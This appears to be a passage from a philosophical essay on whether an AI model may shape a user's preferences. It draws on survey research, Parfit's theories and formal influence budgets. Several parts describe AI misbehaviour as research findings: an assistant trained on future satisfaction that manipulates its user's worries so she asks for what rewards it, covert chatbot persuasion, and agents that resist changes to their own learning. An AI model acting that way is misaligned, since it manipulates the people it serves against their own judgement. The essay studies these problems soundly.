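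Judged by U₀, Ines would do better still to give the assistant the fixed instruction, which she couldn't call off even if her preferences later changed. This would protect the river from an assistant that shaped her preferences, but also from an older Ines who had changed her mind after years of thought. Everitt and colleagues describe the same tendency in machines, where a realistic agent whose utility function is supposed to change as it learns will want to make itself stop learning. Ines's reason to resist shaping is thus also a reason to lock in her present goals, and the older Ines has no say unless her later preferences have some authority of their own.

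## Do people in fact want their preferences left alone?

Anyone who wants something from the world can have a goal-based reason to resist shaping. The original argument makes a stronger assumption in premise 2, that people actually prefer an AI not to shape their preferences, and this might be false. Psychologists have mostly studied related questions, such as whether people want to change their personalities and how much they expect to change over a decade. A few recent surveys and experiments address AI influence directly.

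### Most people want to change something about themselves

Personality psychologists usually describe people by the "Big Five" traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and openness to experience. Hudson and colleagues (2018) report that, on standard questionnaires, about 85 to 95 percent of participants want to move towards the socially desirable end of each trait.

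The share of people who say they want to change their personality depends heavily on the question. According to W. W. Norton's *Personality Change*, a textbook chapter, one survey found that 87 to 97 percent of people would like to change a given trait at least somewhat. In another survey, of more than 15,000 college-age people in over 60 countries, 61 percent said they were currently trying to change an aspect of their personality. A rating scale picks up very mild wishes that a question about current efforts misses. Reynolds (2020), writing for the British Psychological Society, cites a study in which 78 percent wanted to improve on at least one of the five traits. That is lower than the share Hudson and colleagues give for each single trait, so the studies can't have measured the same thing.

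People's wishes to change their own traits have some effect. In *Volitional personality trait change* (2015), the psychologists Nathan Hudson and Chris Fraley ran two 16-week experiments. People who began with the goal of increasing a trait tended to report increases in it and in the daily behaviour that goes with it. These are self-reports, so some participants may have reported a change because they hoped for one.

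Few people would therefore want their whole character to stay the same. But traits are different from preferences, and someone can want to change the first while keeping the second. Ines might want to be more outgoing because it would help her recruit people to the river campaign, and still want all her preferences to stay as they are.

In practice, changes to traits and changes to values are hard to separate, so someone who asks for help with a trait may also get a change of values she never asked for. Brooks (2020), in *The unintended consequence of becoming an empathetic person*, describes research on people who wanted to become more empathetic. As they changed, they also began to place more importance on liberal political ideas, which William Chopik, one of the researchers, thought they might not have intended.

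### The traits people would rather keep

People are less keen to change some parts of themselves than others. For *Do People Want to Be More Moral?*, Jessie Sun and Geoffrey Goodwin asked 800 people to rate their own traits and say how much they wanted to change each one. They also asked 958 others who knew these people well the same questions about them. Both groups wanted less change in honesty, compassion and fairness than in anxiety, sociability and productiveness, even after Sun and Goodwin allowed for how much of each trait people already had. The acquaintances wanted changes similar to those people wanted for themselves, but smaller.

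This could be a stability preference limited to moral character, or it could be simple prudence. *What's in It for Me?* (2025), which draws on four studies, attributes the low priority people give moral improvement to their belief that it would reduce their well-being. A man who doesn't want to become more honest because he would lose friends is not attached to his present level of honesty. We also can't infer from his weak wish to become more honest how strongly he would resist becoming less honest.

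Studies of drugs are more relevant to the question, because a drug changes a person from outside. *Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals* (Riis, Simmons and Goodwin, 2008) reports four studies that asked young, healthy people whether they would take drugs to enhance their own traits. They were much more reluctant to enhance traits that people consider fundamental to who they are, such as social comfort, than less fundamental ones, such as the ability to concentrate. Gizmodo's *If You Could Take a Pill to Improve Your Creativity, Would You?* describes a later survey on the same subject, led by the neuroethicist Laura Cabrera, that covered twelve traits and abilities and more than 1,400 people. *Public attitudes towards moral enhancement* (Specker, Schermer and Reiner, 2017) reports that people in both projects were least open to enhancing the traits they see as fundamental, which include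 empathy and kindness.

However, Riis and colleagues could remove this reluctance by changing an advertising line. When the line presented the drug as enabling people's fundamental self, rather than enhancing it, interest rose and no longer differed between the two kinds of trait. Perhaps people object to becoming someone else but not to becoming more fully themselves. Or perhaps many of them had no settled view and took one from the wording.

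Riis and colleagues also found that people who thought an enhancement morally acceptable were much more likely to want it legal, but not more likely to be willing to take it. This matters to an error theorist who wants to base a ban on preferences, because people's views about what should be legal may rest on moral beliefs, which the error theorist thinks are false, while their willingness to be changed depends on something else. A poll about what should be legal is therefore weak evidence of what people want for themselves.

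### The same change by pill or by video game

Researchers can test whether people have a process preference by holding the result of a change fixed and varying the means. Specker and colleagues did this with 293 American adults. Each read about a 13-year-old bully whose school offers a four-week programme to increase empathy. In one version the child takes a daily pill based on the hormone oxytocin, and in the other the child plays a daily video game. The researchers described the pill and the game as equally safe and effective.

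On a scale from 0 to 100, support for the child's taking part was 42 points lower for the pill than for the game, and participants' willingness to join the programme themselves was 39 points lower. Support for the school making the pill compulsory was about 13 points lower among people who imagined their own child as the bully than among people who imagined someone else's child bullying theirs.

These differences are very large for two routes to the same result, but many participants did not believe that the results were the same. They doubted that the pill was safe or that its effects would last, despite what they had just read. About a third of the comments that gave a reason against the programme objected to using drugs at all, often because drugs are artificial. An AI that rearranges someone's news feed would not provoke that objection. Another 18 percent of these comments called the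 programme superficial, for example because it did not address the causes of the bullying. Specker and colleagues suggest that the public wants the child to understand why bullying is wrong, which is close to a preference for being changed by reasons. But neither version involved deception, so the experiment is better evidence of a preference about means in general than of a preference against hidden influence.

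### Expecting to stay the same

People who say they want to stay as they are may be assuming that they will anyway. In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68, most of them women recruited through a television show's website. They compared how much people of a given age expected to change over the next ten years with how much people ten years older reported having changed over the last ten, matching 18-year-olds with 28-year-olds, for example. At every age, people expected less change than the older group reported. This held for personality in a sample of 7,519 and for the importance of ten basic values in a sample of 2,717.

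In the study of preferences, 7,130 participants named their best friend and their favourite music, food, hobby and kind of holiday. Some then said which of these had been different ten years earlier, and others said which would be different in ten years. Again, people predicted fewer changes than others reported. In a smaller experiment with 170 people, some gave the most they would pay now to see their current favourite band in ten years. Others gave the most they would pay for a concert in the coming week by the band they had loved ten years earlier. People offered more for the future concert, as if they expected their taste to last.

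The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg objected, as David Berreby relates on Big Think, that someone can expect to change without expecting any particular change. Suppose a woman thinks each of her five favourites has a 30 percent chance of being different in ten years. Her best guess is that each one will stay the same, so she predicts no changes. Yet she should expect 1.5 changes on average, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 percent. Quoidbach and colleagues had partly addressed this objection by asking 1,163 people how much they had changed and would change "as a person". The gap between reported and predicted change remained, but that question was not about preferences.

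Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, complained that the evidence for the illusion relied on people's memories of their past selves rather than data on actual change. Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky (2017), in *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change*, supplied such data by following 155 American students for a year and 203 graduating students for four months. On average, participants predicted 0.72 standard deviations less change than they went on to show, mainly because they did not foresee getting worse. Among the students followed for a year, those whose personality ratings fell had predicted a rise of almost 4 points on a 100-point scale but dropped by 12.

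Part of this gap may be noise. Two ratings made months apart differ partly because people answer inconsistently, but a forecast made alongside the first rating doesn't have that problem. Molouki and colleagues used two personality scales in their second group, and the general pattern appeared only on the less reliable one.

Researchers have disagreed about whether people underestimate how much their life satisfaction will change. In 2019 Harris and Busseri examined a survey that had followed Americans for years, and concluded that most people either predicted their future satisfaction accurately or expected too much change. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020), in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, replied that this analysis compared averages, which stay the same if one person's satisfaction rises by two points and another's falls by two. When they measured change person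 by person, in 3,909 people from the same survey, they found that people had underestimated it. The effect is not universal. In the four studies of *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change*, British participants expected less change in the future than they remembered from the past, but Chinese participants expected about as much as they remembered.

None of this research asked people whether they wanted to stay the same, but it makes any answer they might give harder to interpret. Someone who thinks she has finished changing will see no difference between "I want to stay as I am" and "I don't want an AI to change me", because she assumes that an AI that leaves her alone will leave her as she is. If she would in fact change a good deal without the AI, only the first wish gives it a reason to prevent that change.

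### What people say about influence by AI

The broadest evidence about AI comes from *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026), which analysed answers from 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers in 75 countries. Each had written a few sentences telling an AI how to behave. Of the 1,500, 265 (18 percent) rejected AI that takes a position and tries to influence users, 12 (1 percent) wanted it, and 5 had mixed or unclear views. More people objected to this than to any other trait.

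The other 1,218 people did not mention influence. Their answers were about 40 words long and covered whatever came to mind, so their silence could mean anything from indifference to taking neutrality for granted. The category is also mixed. Some objectors wanted the AI to "leave the decision to the human", which is a process preference. Others complained of bias, whether Western, "woke" or commercial, and someone who objects to a slant she dislikes may have no preference about how her own views change. Two people who coded the same answers agreed only moderately. The category may also miss some people who want shaping. One respondent, whom Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale quote under friendliness, wanted AI to encourage people to care about others and all life.

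Prompted questions produce much higher numbers. YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), a survey of 1,082 adult US citizens, asked what publicly available AI tools should be allowed to do, showing each person a random ten items from a longer list. The items about advice drew these answers:

| Should AI tools be allowed to... | Yes | No | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| recommend how people should vote | 8% | 73% | 17% |
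| give definitive medical diagnoses or treatment plans | 18% | 59% | 20% |
| give personalised legal advice | 27% | 45% | 26% |
| offer advice on investments and finance | 39% | 34% | 25% |

A recommendation is open, so people who reject the first item are not objecting to hidden influence. They may not be protecting their own preferences either, since a voter can worry about what an AI will tell everyone else. Still, respondents to the same survey were much more open to AI recommendations on matters of taste, with 19 percent having used AI for entertainment recommendations and another 37 percent willing to consider it. This is roughly what one would expect if people protect their outcome-directed preferences more than their conditional ones. However, people ask for film recommendations, and the question about voting did not specify whether anyone had asked for the advice.

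Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to judge a campaign's plan to contact them about a political issue that mattered to them. The study separately varied whether the campaign aimed to inform or persuade and whether it used a human or a chatbot. People found persuasion less acceptable than information and more threatening to their autonomy. They rated it worse on five of the six measures in the United States and on all six in Britain. Using a chatbot instead of a human also led to worse ratings on five of the six measures in both countries.

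Secrecy cannot explain these results, because the descriptions were open about both the aim and the chatbot. Some people seem to have a process preference that counts against even open persuasion, whether by a human or an AI. But participants had only read about the conversation they were judging.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla studied people who were actually under hidden influence, in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026). All 3,160 participants used a chatbot, and for some of them it covertly argued against their views on an economic policy. These users were more likely to feel that the platform was trying to persuade them, by 0.13 points on a five-point scale, and were less willing to use it in future by a similar amount. They trusted it about as much as other users did, and there was no clear difference in how many messages they sent. The reaction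 fits premise 2, but it is small. It probably understates how much people would mind if they knew, because participants who didn't notice the influence couldn't object to it.

### Why second-order preferences are hard to measure

A smoker who says "I wish I didn't want to smoke" may have a second-order preference, or he may only believe that smoking is bad and that he ought to wish he didn't want to. He would answer a questionnaire the same way in either case. Similarly, a respondent who says that AI should leave people's values alone may be stating a moral belief. If he would stop minding such changes once he gave up that belief, his preference rests on what an error theorist considers a mistake. The error theorist can still count it as a preference people actually have, but it would disappear if everyone accepted error theory.

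Asking people whether they want their preferences left alone can also lead them to form a view on the spot. Few have considered whether a machine should be allowed to change what they want, and the advertising lines in the drug studies show how much wording can sway people who are still making up their minds.

Wanting a change is also different from agreeing to it. Almost everyone in the personality surveys wanted to be different in some way, but they were describing changes they would choose and direct themselves. If an AI made Ines more conscientious without asking her, it would give her what many people say they want, but in a way none of those surveys covered.

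A more direct test could borrow the design of Specker and colleagues. Researchers would tell all participants that an AI will lead them to enjoy vegetables more, and vary whether it does so by open argument, by quietly changing which recipes they see, or at their request. To separate people with a stability preference from those with a process preference, they could add a version in which the AI quietly prevents a change of taste that was about to happen. None of the studies described above made this comparison.

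So far, the process preference has the best support of the three. People's judgements changed a lot when researchers varied the means or the declared aim of the influence, and some of those who rejected influence by AI said they wanted to decide for themselves. Preferences about which preferences to have are probably very common too, since many people want to change their traits, but they can favour shaping as well as oppose it. The evidence for a general stability preference is weak. It concerns a narrower reluctance to have moral or self-defining traits altered, and a single line of advertising weakened that reluctance.

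People also disagree about which processes are acceptable. Some object even to open persuasion, while 8 percent of Americans would let an AI recommend how to vote, and a handful of people in Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's sample asked for an AI that influences its users. Premise 2 is therefore false as a claim about everyone. It is most plausible as the claim that many people would rather an AI did not try to change their political and moral views uninvited.

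## Do such preferences support a ban or only a cost to be weighed?

Suppose Ines would rather an AI left her preferences alone. Her assistant could treat this preference as a constraint, ruling out shaping before it compares the remaining options. Or it could treat the preference as a weight, which counts against shaping but can be outweighed. A ban is a constraint, but premise 1 of the argument for a ban requires only that an AI do whatever best satisfies people's preferences, which means weighing them. The argument therefore needs premise 5, the claim that the preference against shaping outweighs anything shaping could gain.

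### Fifty points

The scores of 40 for leaving Ines's preferences alone and 90 for shaping them left out her stability preference. Suppose that violating it takes v points off the score for shaping. Shaping then scores 90 − v, which is lower than 40 only if v is more than 50. If v is 30, she minds a good deal, but shaping still scores 60 against 40, so the assistant should go ahead.

Even the threshold of 50 depends on the scoring method. In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) describes theories that add points for each fulfilled desire and subtract them for each unfulfilled one. On that method, leaving Ines alone scores 40 + v and shaping scores 90 − v, so the threshold falls to 25.

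Premise 1 also counts everybody's preferences, not only hers. Suppose v is 60, so that Ines's preferences alone come out 40 to 30 against shaping. The factory that pollutes the river employs 200 people who fear for their jobs, and each would gain a tenth of a point if she stopped campaigning. That adds 20 points in favor of shaping, which now wins by 50 to 40. Anglers downstream who want clean water would add points against it. But whether the anglers outweigh the workers does not depend on how much Ines minds being changed.

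A designer might try to exclude preferences about what other people prefer. The workers' preferences would still count, because they want to keep their jobs and don't care what Ines wants as such. Changing her preferences is just the cheapest way to help them. The blog post *Whitman And Wilkinson On Changing Preferences* quotes Glen Whitman on the general problem. Economists in the tradition of Ronald Coase ask who can reduce a harm at the lowest cost, taking everyone's preferences as given. Whitman observes that if actions can change preferences, changing them may sometimes be the cheapest remedy, so that people who live near an airport might come to enjoy it. If AI made preferences cheaper to change, this would be the cheapest remedy more often.

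### What the numbers assume

Parfit says this kind of sum is possible in theory if we can compare the strengths of a person's different desires. The choice of unit makes no difference. In Ines's case, we must also be able to compare the strengths of her old preferences with those of her new ones. The scores of 40 and 90 measure how fully her preferences are satisfied. If she would care only half as much about houseplants as she now cares about the river and her records, 90 points of the new satisfaction would be worth 45 of the old. The gain from shaping would then be 5 points instead of 50, and a stability preference worth 6 would block it. The sum with the workers also assumes that a tenth of a point means the same for each of them as it does for Ines.

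It is also hard to find out what v is, and an assistant that only watches what Ines does will probably miss it. *Recommended Selves* (2026) argues that recommender systems work against their users' second-order desires by design, because they rely on behavioural signals that correlate poorly with those desires. You can't tell from a viewing record whether someone liked a video, found it merely eye-catching, or hated it and never wants to see another. Franklin and colleagues cite Armstrong and Mindermann's 2018 proof that nobody can learn both a person's preferences and how rational she is from observation without adding normative assumptions. Ines may spend every evening on houseplants because she loves them or because she is bad at doing what she wants.

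Asking Ines helps, but her answer may depend on how she is asked. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people express different preferences when they choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. If her ratings implied that v was 35 and the prices she gave implied 70, the two methods would lead to opposite decisions.

Rough comparisons are still possible. Ines surely minds losing her concern for the river more than she would mind switching to another brand of tea. But rough comparisons aren't enough to support premise 5, which is that the preference against shaping always prevails. As a claim about the strength of preferences, that is almost certainly false for some people and some changes, so anyone who wants a ban has to defend it with a rule other than adding up those strengths.

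### Putting second-order preferences first

The assistant could rank its options by Ines's second-order preferences and use her first-order preferences only to break ties. Then v would only have to be positive, rather than greater than 50.

Franklin and colleagues warn against this rule when they say that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong first-order one. Suppose Ines's landlord is about to renovate her building. She strongly wants quiet, but also has a weak wish not to be someone who needs it. If the meta-preference always came first, the assistant would try to make her more tolerant of noise before looking for somewhere quieter for her to live.

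Parfit shows that we can't adopt a stricter version that ignores every desire a person would prefer not to have. Someone in great pain has a very strong desire not to be in that state. She would also prefer not to have this desire, because if she didn't dislike her state it wouldn't be painful. A theory that ignored unwanted desires would therefore imply that great pain cannot be bad for her.

Some people may want their second-order preferences to take priority, and others may not. For those who do, the priority would be based on what they themselves want. Franklin and colleagues point out that many theories identify a person's interests with what she would want after calm, informed reflection, yet some people feel that their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives. Even if Ines does want her second-order preferences to take priority, that is a third-order preference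 with its own strength, and one can ask again whether it settles the matter or only adds weight. A theorist who says it settles the matter is adding a rule that didn't come from Ines.

This priority would not amount to a ban either. Ines would like to be rid of her urge to collect records, so the priority would require the assistant to remove it. If she also had a faint wish to care less about the river, the assistant would have to grant that wish too, whatever then happened to the river.

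### Treating refusal as a veto

A veto avoids the measurement problem because it needs only a yes or a no. Ashton and Franklin want recommenders to ask users for consent, which would give each user a veto if a "no" were always final. Ines could then refuse the houseplants even if v were only 2, and the 200 workers could not outvote her. She could also accept changes she wanted, so a veto suits a process preference better than a flat ban does.

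Refusing a preference change can make sense even when its advantages outweigh its disadvantages, which is one reply to the objection that a veto lets people turn down what would be better for them. Heathwood (2020), in *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*, imagines a billionaire who offers you a new city, new friends and a new career, none of which appeals to you, along with a pill that will gradually make you want them and stop missing your old life. Heathwood believes the new life would be better for him, since it would fulfil far more of the desires he would then have. Yet he says he wouldn't contemplate accepting the offer, and that refusing doesn't seem irrational. The forum post *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* goes further, suggesting that someone who prefers not to take such a pill could be worse off for taking it, even if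 her lifetime satisfaction rose.

The veto also has problems. It gives a whim the same force as a lifelong conviction, and it is hard to apply to influence that passes from one person to another. Suppose Ines's father lets the assistant broaden his taste in music, then plays her his new favorites, and her taste changes too. If she can veto this indirect influence, she can stop her father from accepting a change he wants, but if she can't, the assistant can change her preferences through him. Kanwal and Tran note that in groups such indirect effects "cannot be reduced to individual optimization".

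Many people would probably like a veto over changes to themselves. Some of the crowdworkers who described how an AI should behave wanted it to leave decisions to the human. But a ban requires Ines's refusal to override the wishes of people who want her changed, and a factory worker can consistently want a veto for himself but not for her. The factory workers might still agree to a veto for everyone, with each giving up the chance to have others changed in return for protection. An error theorist can recommend that bargain to people who need the protection, but has less to offer the factory owner if he controls the AI.

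### A rule for everyone because most people want one

Weighing gains against losses might also support a general ban. Suppose 70 percent of people would lose 10 points each from being shaped, counting their dislike of it, and 30 percent would gain 20. If an AI could tell the two groups apart, it would do best to shape only the second. If it couldn't, shaping everyone would make people lose an average of 1 point each, since 0.7 × 10 is 7 and 0.3 × 20 is 6. A ban would then be better than shaping everyone, even if second-order preferences had no special priority.

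For someone who starts from preferences alone, the most promising argument for a firm ban is that preferences are hard to measure. The company estimating how much users mind shaping would often be the one profiting from it, so people have reason to distrust its estimates. But this argument supports a ban only while preferences remain hard to measure. If the people who would gain from shaping can ask for it, a ban on uninvited shaping does better than a complete ban, by an average of 6 points per person.

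A rule can also have majority support without producing the highest total. If each member of the minority gained 30 points instead of 20, shaping everyone would raise the average by 2 points, even though 70 percent of people would lose points. Forbidding shaping in that case because most people oppose it requires an appeal to majority rule, which premise 1 does not include. People may well want majorities to settle such questions, but the preferences of a minority that wants something else count too.

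### The addict who never runs out

Under each of these rules, shaping still counts as bringing a gain, but the rule is meant to keep that gain from deciding the matter. A preference theorist can instead deny that satisfying a newly created desire is a gain at all. Parfit imagines telling someone who believes in adding up desires that he is about to improve her life by injecting her with an addictive drug. She will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection, and he will give her ample supplies. Neither the desire nor the injection is pleasant or painful. Going without the drug for more than an hour would hurt, but she will never have to.

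She would rather not become an addict, and afterwards she will always regret it. But she won't mind very much, because only the thought of being addicted and the nuisance of carrying the drug around will bother her. If each morning's injection adds 10 points and each day's regret subtracts 2, she gains 8 points a day. Theories that add up all of a person's desires, which Parfit calls Summative, imply that he has done her a favour, and he rejects them partly for this reason. They would protect Ines even less than the first calculation did. On a scale that stops at 100, the assistant could gain at most 60 points by changing her. If strong new desires add to the total, it can always create and satisfy another one, so no finite v would protect her.

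Parfit prefers what he calls Global theories, which count only a person's preferences about her whole life, or about some part of it considered as a whole. The addict's morning desires don't count, because she has already taken them into account in preferring not to be addicted. Under a Global theory, Ines would compare a life in which she campaigns for the river with a life of houseplants. If she ranks the first higher, the daily satisfactions of the second can't outweigh that ranking.

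An error theorist can use such a theory, since it describes what people prefer and does not say that one life is objectively better than another. But she cannot use Parfit's reason for choosing it. He thinks it gives more plausible answers about what is good for the addict, and she cannot treat those answers as facts about value. She would have to say instead that people want their rankings of whole lives to guide anyone who acts on their behalf.

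Heathwood doubts that the example works. He finds it hard to imagine someone who strongly wants an injection, knows she is getting it, and still wants it while she gets it, but feels no pleasure. Parfit himself suggests that an experience is pleasant if the person wants it while having it, so the injections should be pleasant. The "addict" then resembles someone whose friend has introduced her to a harmless food that she craves and eats every day. Heathwood also finds the term "global preference" unclear. Each morning the addict could consider that day's injection as a whole, and her desire for it would then seem to count as global.

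His objection that matters most for a ban is that nobody has explained why a weaker preference about one's life as a whole should override stronger daily ones. He compares the addict to a person whose severe religious upbringing has left her averse to innocent pleasures that she regularly enjoys. He thinks that if she can't get rid of the aversion, she does best to put up with it and enjoy the pleasures. A defender of Parfit can reply that people sometimes want their view of their whole life to prevail over their cravings. That would be true of only some people, as with the priority for second-order preferences.

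The addict also regrets her addiction whichever way her life goes, while Ines might come to prefer the life of houseplants. Parfit's way of settling such conflicts reintroduces weighing. He says that if he would be glad to have stayed at home with *King Lear* and also glad to have gone to a party, the better evening is the one he would be much gladder to have chosen. A Global theory would therefore protect Ines only if the assistant failed to make her very glad of the change.

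### Charging for unwanted preferences

Even if Ines's preference is only a weight, it can change what companies do. *Preference Pollution* (George 2001) argues that markets ignore people's desires about their desires, and that the standard economic definition of efficiency is enough to show this. *Unpreferred Preferences* (George 2001) argues that because the law recognises no property rights in a person's preferences, markets too often change them for the worse and too seldom for the better, as that person judges it. This is an internal ground because the person's own judgement is the standard.

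Preference shaping can be compared to pollution. A factory that doesn't pay for the damage it does to a river will pollute too much. Similarly, suppose a company can earn 5 dollars a month by getting Ines attached to houseplants, and she would pay 8 to stay as she is. The company will go ahead because it doesn't bear her loss. A charge of 8 dollars would stop it. But if the company stood to earn 12, it would pay the charge and change her anyway, whereas a ban would forbid the change however much the company stood to earn.

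*No Such Thing as Free Brain Time* (2025) proposes a charge of this kind, a Pigouvian tax, for capturing attention. Such a tax makes a business pay for the harm it does to others. The paper cites a 2019 argument by Newman against giving people "attention rights" instead, because they would conflict intractably with companies' speech rights. A legal veto over persuasion by AI would run into the same conflict. But a tax on the company does nothing for Ines unless she receives the money. A property right would serve her better, since she could sell her consent or refuse at any price.

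George's reasoning also favours some shaping. In *Are Unpreferred Preferences Weak in Symbolic Content?*, George (2004) says he has shown that markets underproduce preferences that people judge better than the ones they replace. For example, nobody makes money by helping Ines lose her urge to collect records. A ban on all shaping would worsen this shortage, while a system of charges could include a subsidy for changes that people want.

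### A budget for influence

Engineers can build a penalty into the AI by subtracting points for each unit of preference change it causes. Ashton and Franklin discuss a 2022 recommender by Micah Carroll and colleagues that penalises "unnatural" shifts, meaning those that differ from the shifts a user would undergo if the recommendations were random. Ashton and Franklin object that the penalty ignores whether the user welcomes the shift. Like any penalty, it also leaves the system free to shape people whenever the gain is large enough.

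Kanwal and Tran use limits instead of charges. Their system maximises an estimate of a person's well-being, but only among policies that stay within certain bounds. The bound on influence compares the person's expected preferences under the AI's policy π with her expected preferences under a baseline policy π₀. If θₜ stands for her preferences at time t and d for a measure of distance, the gap at time t is

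Δ(t) = d(E[θₜ under π], E[θₜ under π₀])

and a policy is admissible only if

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δₘₐₓ at every t

where B is a budget for total influence over the period and δₘₐₓ is the largest gap allowed at any one time. Suppose one measures Ines's interest in houseplants by the weekly hours she wants to spend on them, with one step per month, a budget of 12 and a maximum gap of 3. Over a year, the assistant may keep her 1 hour above the baseline for all twelve months, or 2 hours above it for six months if she then returns to it. It may never move her by 4.

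How much weaker this is than a ban depends on the length of the period. A lasting shift uses some of the budget every month, so if the same 12 points had to cover ten years, the assistant could make a permanent change of only six minutes a week. A shift in the last few months of the period uses little of it. The formula also compares averages, so a policy with an even chance of making Ines love or loathe houseplants might leave her expected preferences at the baseline and use none of the budget.

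The formula measures influence from a baseline, so it also limits how far the assistant may keep Ines's urge to collect from fading. A stability preference would allow the assistant to do this. But the budget treats open argument and hidden influence alike. Kanwal and Tran add other limits that partly make up for this.

| Limit | Condition | How it would apply to Ines |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | The sum over time of γᵗ × (conflict between her wants, goals, identity and values) ≤ a set tolerance, where γ discounts later conflict | Rules out feeding a craving for records that keeps working against her wish to save |
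| Reflective endorsement | Her dissatisfaction with the whole course of events, judged by her preferences at time T, ≤ a set tolerance | Rules out changes she ends up regretting, but not ones she ends up enjoying |
| Epistemic integrity | The expected factual error in beliefs that shape her preferences does not increase from one step to the next | Rules out weakening her concern with false reports that the river is clean |

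They also want an AI that is unsure what someone prefers to keep her future options open, though they give no formula for this.

Kanwal and Tran call all these limits "meta-preferences", a term they take from Franklin and colleagues, who use it for something that a particular person has. Kanwal and Tran use it for a restriction on the AI's policy, and they describe their list as one possible set of normative choices, "not uniquely correct". The well-being that their system pursues also includes "objective dimensions of human flourishing", which an error theorist would have to remove. The theorist could keep the formulas and let people fill in the numbers, so that someone who enjoys being surprised by her own tastes could choose a large B and Ines a very small one. But Ines couldn't sensibly choose zero if she wanted to keep using the assistant, since almost any help it gave her would have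 some effect on what she wants.

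## Which preferences decide, those held before the change or those after it?

Suppose the assistant goes ahead. A year later Ines has a flat full of houseplants, has stopped going to meetings about the river, and says she is glad of the change. Premise 4 of the argument for a ban counts the preferences she held before the shaping, which were against it, but her present preferences are in favour of it. She has held both sets, so an internal ground could rest on either, and an error theorist can't choose between them by calling the earlier ones better. It also isn't obvious that the earlier ones should decide because they came first, since few people would live at forty by the preferences they had at fifteen. Anyone defending the argument therefore has to explain why her earlier objection counts for more than her later approval.

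### The Russian and his wife

Parfit imagines a young Russian in the nineteenth century who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically unless his wife consents to revoke it, and he makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks her to (*Parfit and the Russians*). If he loses his ideals, she is to regard her husband "only as his corrupted later self" (Futility Closet, *Persons and Promises*, 2016). The ideals do fade, he inherits the land, and he tells her he releases her from the promise.

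The wife thinks the man she made the promise to no longer exists, so nobody can release her from it. If she is right, the earlier preferences decide because they belonged to someone else, and the man in front of her cannot revoke them.

But the same view of persons also supports an argument against the young man. In *Later selves and moral principles*, Parfit (1973) argued that the psychological connections between the stages of a life come in degrees, and that where they are weak, past commitments bind less. If the landowner is nearly a stranger to the young socialist, then the socialist was giving away a stranger's land. An error theorist could not use either argument as it stands, because both concern what the wife owes to whom. The error theorist would say that the wife has heard two incompatible requests and must decide which she wants to grant.

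An AI assistant can be in the wife's position. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe Alice, who has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. So far this is the Russian's case with lower stakes. Carroll and colleagues then suppose that the assistant was trained with rewards for Alice's future satisfaction, and that it learned to soothe her worries about her health because this satisfied her more than constant encouragement to eat well. She ends up truly satisfied. Unlike the Russian's wife, who did nothing to weaken his ideals, this assistant helped produce the request it now has to judge.

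### Glad either way

Lawyers and economists faced a version of this problem when evaluating nudges, which are changes in how options are presented that steer people without forbidding anything. A common test is whether a nudge makes people better off as they themselves judge it. Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, separates cases where people already have a clear preference, or are struggling with self-control, from cases where they would be content with either outcome or where the nudge itself produces the preferences they later judge it by. Ines's houseplants are an example of the last kind.

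Paul and Sunstein (2025) conclude in *As Judged by Themselves* that the test gives no unique answer for life-changing choices, because people might be happy whatever they choose. This weakens the case for shaping as much as the case against it. Ines would be glad of the change if she got houseplants, but she would also be glad to have avoided it if she kept campaigning. If later approval were enough to justify a choice, it would justify both. Paul and Sunstein think that comparing welfare directly might settle such cases, though they see serious doubts about whether the two lives can be compared.

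*Prudence for Changing Selves*, by the philosopher Krister Bykvist (2006), starts from the opposite kind of case. Suppose you know that you will prefer to be single if you marry and to be married if you stay single. Bykvist concludes that what it is prudent for you to do depends on how you would feel about the life you led, and that how you would have felt about a life if you had never led it is irrelevant.

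In Ines's case, this means ignoring what she would have thought about houseplants if she had spent those years campaigning. The assistant can still compare a campaigner who is 40 percent satisfied with a houseplant lover who is 90 percent satisfied, which favors the houseplants. But Ines actually holds her objection today, before either life has begun, so Bykvist's point alone isn't enough to dismiss it.

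Bykvist, in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, argues that there is a more basic problem than choosing a standard. Anyone who holds both that our preferences determine what is better for us and that our desires determine what is good for us risks incoherence. Adding some details to the marriage example shows how. Suppose that if you were married, you would mildly want to be married but want even more to be single, and that if you were single, you would be averse to being single. Marriage then brings you something good and single life something bad, so marriage is better for you. But once married you would prefer to be single, so single life is better for you.

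Richard Pettigrew, also a philosopher, looks for a compromise between a person's earlier and later selves. In LSE's *Dementia, decision making and changing selves*, he recalls wondering whether someone deciding to become a parent should use her current values or the ones that parenthood would probably give her. Drawing partly on Parfit's view of persons, he treats a person as a group of past, present and future selves and scores each option by a weighted average of their values. He later applied this to nudges because of a worry, raised by Paul and Sunstein in 2019, that people may judge a nudge legitimate afterwards only because it has changed their values.

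Suppose Ines today has weight w and Ines a year from now has the rest, 1 − w. If the assistant leaves her alone, both give the result 40. If it shapes her, today's Ines gives the result 10 and the later Ines gives it 90. The average is

10w + 90(1 − w) = 90 − 80w

which is above 40 whenever w is less than 0.625. Today's Ines can stop the change only if she holds at least five-eighths of the weight. If every year counted equally, and she had one year before the change and thirty after it, she would hold about 3 percent.

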